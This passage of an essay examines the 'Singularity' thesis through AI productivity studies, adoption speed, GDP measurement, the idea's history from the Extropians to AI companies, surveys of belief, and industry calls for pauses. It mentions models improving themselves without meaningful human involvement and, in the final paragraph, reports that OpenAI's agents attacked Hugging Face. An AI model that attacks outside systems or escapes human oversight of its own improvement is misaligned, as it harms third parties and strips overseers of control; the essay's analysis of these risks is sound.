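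The example with two kinds of task can produce similar numbers. With an elasticity of 0.5, if writing code were 36 per cent of the work behind a release, writing 2.8 times as much code would raise releases by 30 per cent. Infinitely fast coding would raise them by only 56 per cent, because people would still have to decide what to build, check it and get it to users. MIT Sloan also stresses that faster coding doesn't necessarily lead to more finished products.

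*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Accepted code changes per developer nearly doubled, and the share that had to be reversed did not rise. However, reviews took about 12 per cent longer once developers adopted AI, and the company's spending on AI tools per change rose more than tenfold. The order itself made little difference. Most of the gain went to developers who had used AI more, which suggests that using it well takes practice, although better developers may have used it more.

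Both studies measured software, one of the easiest industries for AI to speed up. In other industries, output could lag further behind the speed-up in individual tasks, unless AI also takes over the tasks that cause the delay.

### How quickly firms adopt AI

A technology can't speed up the economy until people use it. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption will take decades, even if AI improves quickly. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, persuading people to use those products and reorganising work around them.

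Factory owners gained little at first from replacing one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The main gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building, and that took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because organisations need experience of real use before they trust a system.

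The blogger Scott Alexander replied in 2025 that professionals such as doctors and lawyers had taken up chatbots without waiting for their institutions. Individuals have adopted AI quickly, but they don't use it for much of their work. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that Americans used AI in 5.7 per cent of their work hours in mid-2025, up from 4.1 per cent in late 2024. If AI had made people twice as productive in those hours, total output would have risen by less than 6 per cent. The figure is more than a year old, though, and agents that work for hours on their own have spread since then.

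In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they agreed with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Both sides accepted that AI will be a normal technology until much stronger systems exist, and that systems able to do everything people do would not be normal. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan made a similar exception for recursive self-improvement.

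That exception matters because electric motors could not redesign the factory. An AI system that can do a whole job might join a firm like a remote employee, without much reorganisation, and might even plan the reorganisation. Bontadini and colleagues treat coordination as a separate task that usually resists automation but that AI is beginning to do in part. If AI learned to do it well, the forty years that factories needed to adapt to electric motors would be a poor guide to how long firms will need to adapt to AI. Firms would still have to wait for people to approve changes and for builders to put up new factories.

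### If GDP falls while life improves

Sanders reports that in his December 2026 interview, Altman called AI "massively deflationary" and said that "GDP may go down" while people's quality of life goes up a lot. GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of the goods and services an economy produces, mostly at the prices people pay for them. One measure of GDP can fall even as quality of life rises.

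Suppose people buy ten million medical consultations a year at $100 each, and AI cuts the price to $1. If they then buy fifty million, spending falls from $1 billion to $50 million, and GDP at current prices falls with it. Economists usually judge growth by real GDP, which corrects for price changes and so would reflect the fivefold rise in consultations.

Real GDP could still miss much of the benefit. If people stop paying doctors and ask a free chatbot instead, the paid consultations disappear from GDP and nothing replaces them. Nordhaus looked for unmeasured gains of this kind and did not find enough to change his conclusion, but he was writing before modern chatbots. The Stanford lab plans to add a measure called GDP-B to its tracker to capture some of these gains.

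Real GDP also gives less weight to things as they get cheaper. If consultations make up only 0.1 per cent of spending, doubling their number again adds only about 0.1 per cent to output. Housing and personal care would make up more of the total, and if they didn't improve, growth would stay slow. Real GDP is therefore a poor measure of how fast technology is changing, though it is a reasonable measure of an economy in which people still lack housing and care.

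The Singularity thesis is about technology, so slow GDP growth would not refute it. But anyone who expects technology to accelerate without faster GDP growth needs another measure, such as years of healthy life or the hours a person must work to pay for a home. Altman's example, an end to the common cold, would reduce the number of days people are ill. It would lower GDP through lost sales of cold remedies and raise it through fewer missed days of work.

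Physical measures avoid the problem of prices. If machines were multiplying quickly, they would need much more energy even if each became more efficient. In July 2026, the Stanford lab found that American energy use was growing at about its usual rate and electricity generation only slightly faster than usual.

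## How the belief spread and who holds it

In 2026 the chief executive of OpenAI, the founders of Stripe and a lecturer at the IMF all said that the Singularity had begun, though economic statistics did not clearly show it. In the early 1990s hardly anyone outside science fiction and a few small discussion groups talked about the idea. It later reached bankers and investors through a series of organisations, each of which changed it.

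### From the Extropians to the AI companies

The Extropians were the first to build a movement around ideas like these. The philosopher Max More and his friend Tom Bell started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and the movement's email list attracted Hanson, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Extropians wanted to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind, and most trusted markets more than governments. Like Vinge, they expected greater-than-human minds, but they viewed the prospect with what they called "dynamic optimism" rather than dread.

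Not all of them expected a Singularity. In an online debate that Hanson organised in 1998, More argued that even superhuman minds would have to deal with slower people, companies and institutions. He therefore expected surges of progress instead of a single break. Economists who write about bottlenecks make much the same point today.

In 1991 an Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" for anyone who believed in the Singularity. The word later came to mean an activist who tries to bring the Singularity about. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky described the Singularity as possible, good for the world and not mystical, and asked supporters to work towards it. That year he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to make the Singularity happen sooner. He still expected an intelligence explosion, but within eight months he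 had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned to the problem of building one that was.

The institute ran the Singularity Summits, a series of public conferences, from 2006 to 2012. Speakers included Kurzweil and critics such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, and Yudkowsky presented his three schools there in 2007. The summits also brought researchers and investors together. Hassabis spoke at the 2010 summit and used the occasion to approach Peter Thiel, a donor to the institute. Thiel's venture fund became one of the first backers of Hassabis's company, DeepMind. In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and called him "critical in the decision to start OpenAI".

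Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded, opened in 2009 at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley. It taught executives and entrepreneurs how to use exponentially improving technologies against problems such as hunger and disease. It kept Kurzweil's exponential curves and his promise that technology would solve such problems, but machines that redesign themselves were a much smaller part of its teaching. At the end of 2012 it took over the summits. The Singularity Institute, where the people most worried about an intelligence explosion worked, soon dropped "Singularity" from its name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

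The founders of the AI companies held some of these beliefs before they had products to sell. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. For the next decade company leaders mostly talked about AGI. Amodei used "the Singularity" in 2024 for a scenario he rejected, but Altman put the word in the title of his 2025 essay. Company leaders have kept the ideas of a feedback loop, faster science and the end of disease, but they have mostly dropped Vinge's claim that nobody can foresee what comes afterwards.

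### Investors and the IMF

The Collison brothers' letter about the singularity explained Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch between AI models, for a reported $7.5 billion or more. TechSpot quotes Stripe as saying "we decided" that January 1 marked the beginning of the singularity, and that it had operated on that basis since. A company can adopt such a working assumption without having found evidence for it.

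Anthropic presented the feedback loop to investors. Its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, became available on October 26, 2026. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, found both an "age of miracles" and "existential risks to society" in it. On its website for the sale, Anthropic told investors that AI could, if people manage it well, "solve problems that have resisted generations of human effort".

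The core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic also lists the loop among its risks. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes its warning that flaws in today's models could pass into their successors and compound with each version. Anthropic adds that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own progress "until after it has occurred". This is more modest than the claim that no one can imagine what follows the Singularity, since it concerns only what the company can measure.

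Clark's lecture brought the word to the IMF, but hosting him did not mean the IMF adopted his view. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) covered the lecture alongside a note in which IMF staff expected infrastructure and the speed of adoption to shape the economic gains. Kurtenbach reports that on the panel the day before, the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, said that about 10 per cent of jobs might be new or transformed, and worried that young people who would once have gone into professional work would serve coffee instead. She and the governor of the Bank of Canada, who compared the effect on jobs to that of freer trade, were describing a large economic change of a familiar kind.

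By the end of the year the business press was using "singularity" for almost any big question about AI, including questions that weren't about how fast technology will advance. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), part of a package called "Welcome to the Singularity", collected six people's views on whether AI can share human values, whether people should merge their brains with it, and whether it will become conscious.

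### How many people believe it

Surveys have measured belief in parts of the thesis, and the results vary greatly depending on which part is asked about and who answers. The best-known survey of experts is *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Katja Grace and colleagues. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. One question presented the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. Twenty-nine per cent thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21 per cent gave it about an even chance, and 50 per cent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

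The question begins with an "if", so a researcher could accept the argument and still expect AI never to do nearly all the research. When Grace's team repeated the question in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, a majority gave the argument at least about an even chance of being right, up from half in the first survey. Both surveys were done before AI agents wrote most of the code at leading companies, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

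*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the American public's expectations of AI with those of Anthropic's staff. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports samples of 10,980 US adults and 1,334 employees, surveyed in August 2026. The table combines results from both.

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
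| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of their working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| Say that AI cuts a task it suits to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| US economic growth in 2030 that their answers imply (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The question about a Nobel-level discovery is about what AI will be able to do. Someone could answer yes without believing that all technology will speed up, since human scientists make several such discoveries every year without causing a Singularity. People answered before OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, so more of the public might say yes now.

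Sacher and colleagues, who include the economist Charles Jones, calculated these growth rates by putting each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. The respondents did not forecast growth themselves. At 17.1 per cent a year the American economy would double in about four and a half years, which has never happened, but this is still well below the 30 per cent that Davidson calls explosive. The public's 5.4 per cent would be more than twice the usual rate. People who expect AI to do only a quarter of their work may not realise how much growth that would imply, or the model may overestimate the growth that such modest expectations imply.

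The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong in both groups. They suggest the groups share a theory of the labour market but differ in their experience of AI. That is plausible, since Anthropic's staff use the strongest models all day. But people who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and those who own its shares gain if others agree. A survey of heavy users at companies that don't sell AI would help separate these causes.

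### The religious explanation

The science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod called the Singularity "the rapture for nerds", a reference to the belief among some Christians that Jesus will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci found four features of ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world in the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil. Both groups of writers divide the world into two opposed sides, feel out of place in it as it is, expect a perfect new world to replace it soon, and expect to enter that world in new and better bodies. The ancient texts set good against evil, while the modern ones, Geraci argued, set the intelligent machine against the mortal body, and the new body is a computer running a copy of the mind.

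The philosopher John Gray reached a similar conclusion in *The Immortalization Commission* (2011). He placed Kurzweil in a line of people who hoped that science would defeat death, including the Victorians who investigated séances and the Bolsheviks who preserved Lenin's corpse. In Gray's view, such people give up religion but keep its hope of salvation.

The comparison to religion fits Kurzweil well. He expects people to live as long as they want, and has kept his late father's papers in the hope of recreating him in software. It fits Vinge less well, because his Singularity doesn't promise to save anyone and might kill everyone. Critics can still call that religious, since the Book of Revelation also describes great destruction. Carpenter compares Anthropic's prospectus to Revelation because of its warnings, while Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, compares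 its premise to the rapture because of the power it seems to promise. Since the comparison can be made with both hopeful and catastrophic forecasts, we learn little about either from it.

One version of the religious explanation can be tested. If people believe in the Singularity because they hope to escape death, they should expect it just before the end of their own lives. The computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed this pattern among colleagues who predicted mind copying, and Kelly named it the Maes-Garreau law. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for the pattern in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI but did not find it. More than a third of the forecasters put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, whatever their age. The Singularity Institute had collected the predictions and had an interest in the answer, but the result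 suggests that fear of death influences forecasts less than the convenience of a date about twenty years away, which is soon enough to matter but too distant for the forecaster to be proved wrong soon.

If the thesis had a religious origin, it could still be true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian priest and physicist, proposed that the universe began as a "primeval atom". Some scientists distrusted the idea because it sounded like the Creation, but astronomers later found the radiation that such a beginning would have left behind. Kurzweil also appeals to evidence, telling his critics that his forecasts come from data on computing. Others can check those data, which have turned out less favourable than he expected.

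How much other people should learn from someone's belief depends partly on how that person came to hold it. If Anthropic's staff would expect rapid progress whatever the evidence, their 91 per cent reflects faith and gives other people no reason to expect it too. Amodei has expressed some of the same discomfort. In his 2024 essay he complained about AI leaders who talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation, and thought it dangerous to see practical goals in religious terms.

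### The commercial explanation

Companies that sell AI also gain when others believe in the Singularity. Garfinkle reports that Anthropic plans to spend as much as $567 billion on computing. It took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate the computing bill would take all of its sales for more than eight years. The plan makes sense only if sales keep growing very fast, and an AI that speeds up all of science would be a reason to expect that growth.

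Gruber goes further, arguing that the share sale makes sense only for someone who thinks Anthropic is about to win a race to a "godlike super intelligence" that will take over the world. But Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than twelve times what it was a year earlier, and an investor could buy the shares because of that growth without thinking about a Singularity. Stripe also earns money when AI companies do well, since it handles their payments and helps them charge customers by how much AI they use. According to TechSpot, 88 per cent of the companies on Forbes's list of fifty leading AI businesses reportedly use its platform.

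Warnings can help sales too, because a product that might endanger humanity must be powerful. *MIT Technology Review* called Anthropic's public messaging a master class in "narrative capture", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Its length is weak evidence of salesmanship, though, because shareholders can sue a company over risks it failed to disclose. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in the prospectus, mentioning existential risk only briefly, to sound like a normal company.

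Commercial motives do not easily explain how the belief began, since Good, Vinge and the Extropians had no AI to sell, and in several cases people held the belief before they started a company. Money can still explain why the belief became so prominent. Suppose a hundred people start AI companies, half of them expecting a Singularity and half expecting a useful product. If investors give more to those who promise more, the believers will soon run the biggest companies, even if everyone is honest about what they expect.

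When Clark published his IMF lecture, he described himself as a narrator of what is happening in AI, one of the people making it happen, and a translator between communities. He said he was trying to be truthful and clear about his own culpability. Even readers who believe him may want evidence from people without a stake in the answer.

### The calls for limits

The leaders of AI companies have also asked for limits on the process they predict, which is hard to explain as ordinary salesmanship. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026, while preparing to sell shares, Anthropic warned that its models might soon improve themselves without meaningful human involvement and urged an industry-wide pause. In September Anthropic proposed that the leading companies find a coordinated way to pause, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. At the IMF meeting the next month,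 Clark said that "it cannot only be companies making these decisions", according to Kurtenbach.

Amodei gave details in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let governments block dangerous training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

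The wait would set a minimum generation time. Li and colleagues found that growth can still be extremely fast with such a minimum, so Amodei's proposal would give people time to test each model without preventing an intelligence explosion. Altman's December proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence would restrict the outcome more directly, but a regulator would need a way to measure intelligence, and researchers have not agreed on one.

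Critics see a commercial motive here as well. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Expensive tests would burden a small rival more than Anthropic. The company had also secretly circulated draft legislation to American lawmakers. After the draft leaked, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for regulation, asked why anyone should trust Anthropic. Newsroom America reports that Amodei answered by citing the company's old strategy of a "race to the top", in which a responsible company at the frontier raises the standard for the others.

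A company's unilateral actions are better evidence of its sincerity than its requests. OpenAI slowed its development in August and lost some progress, but it was responding to a failure of its own security after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company, according to Mowshowitz, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. That is consistent with its warning to investors that it will lose unless it closes the loop. A company can sincerely want a limit on the whole industry's pace and still refuse to slow down alone because, as Vinge argued in 1993, whoever stops lets a competitor get there first.
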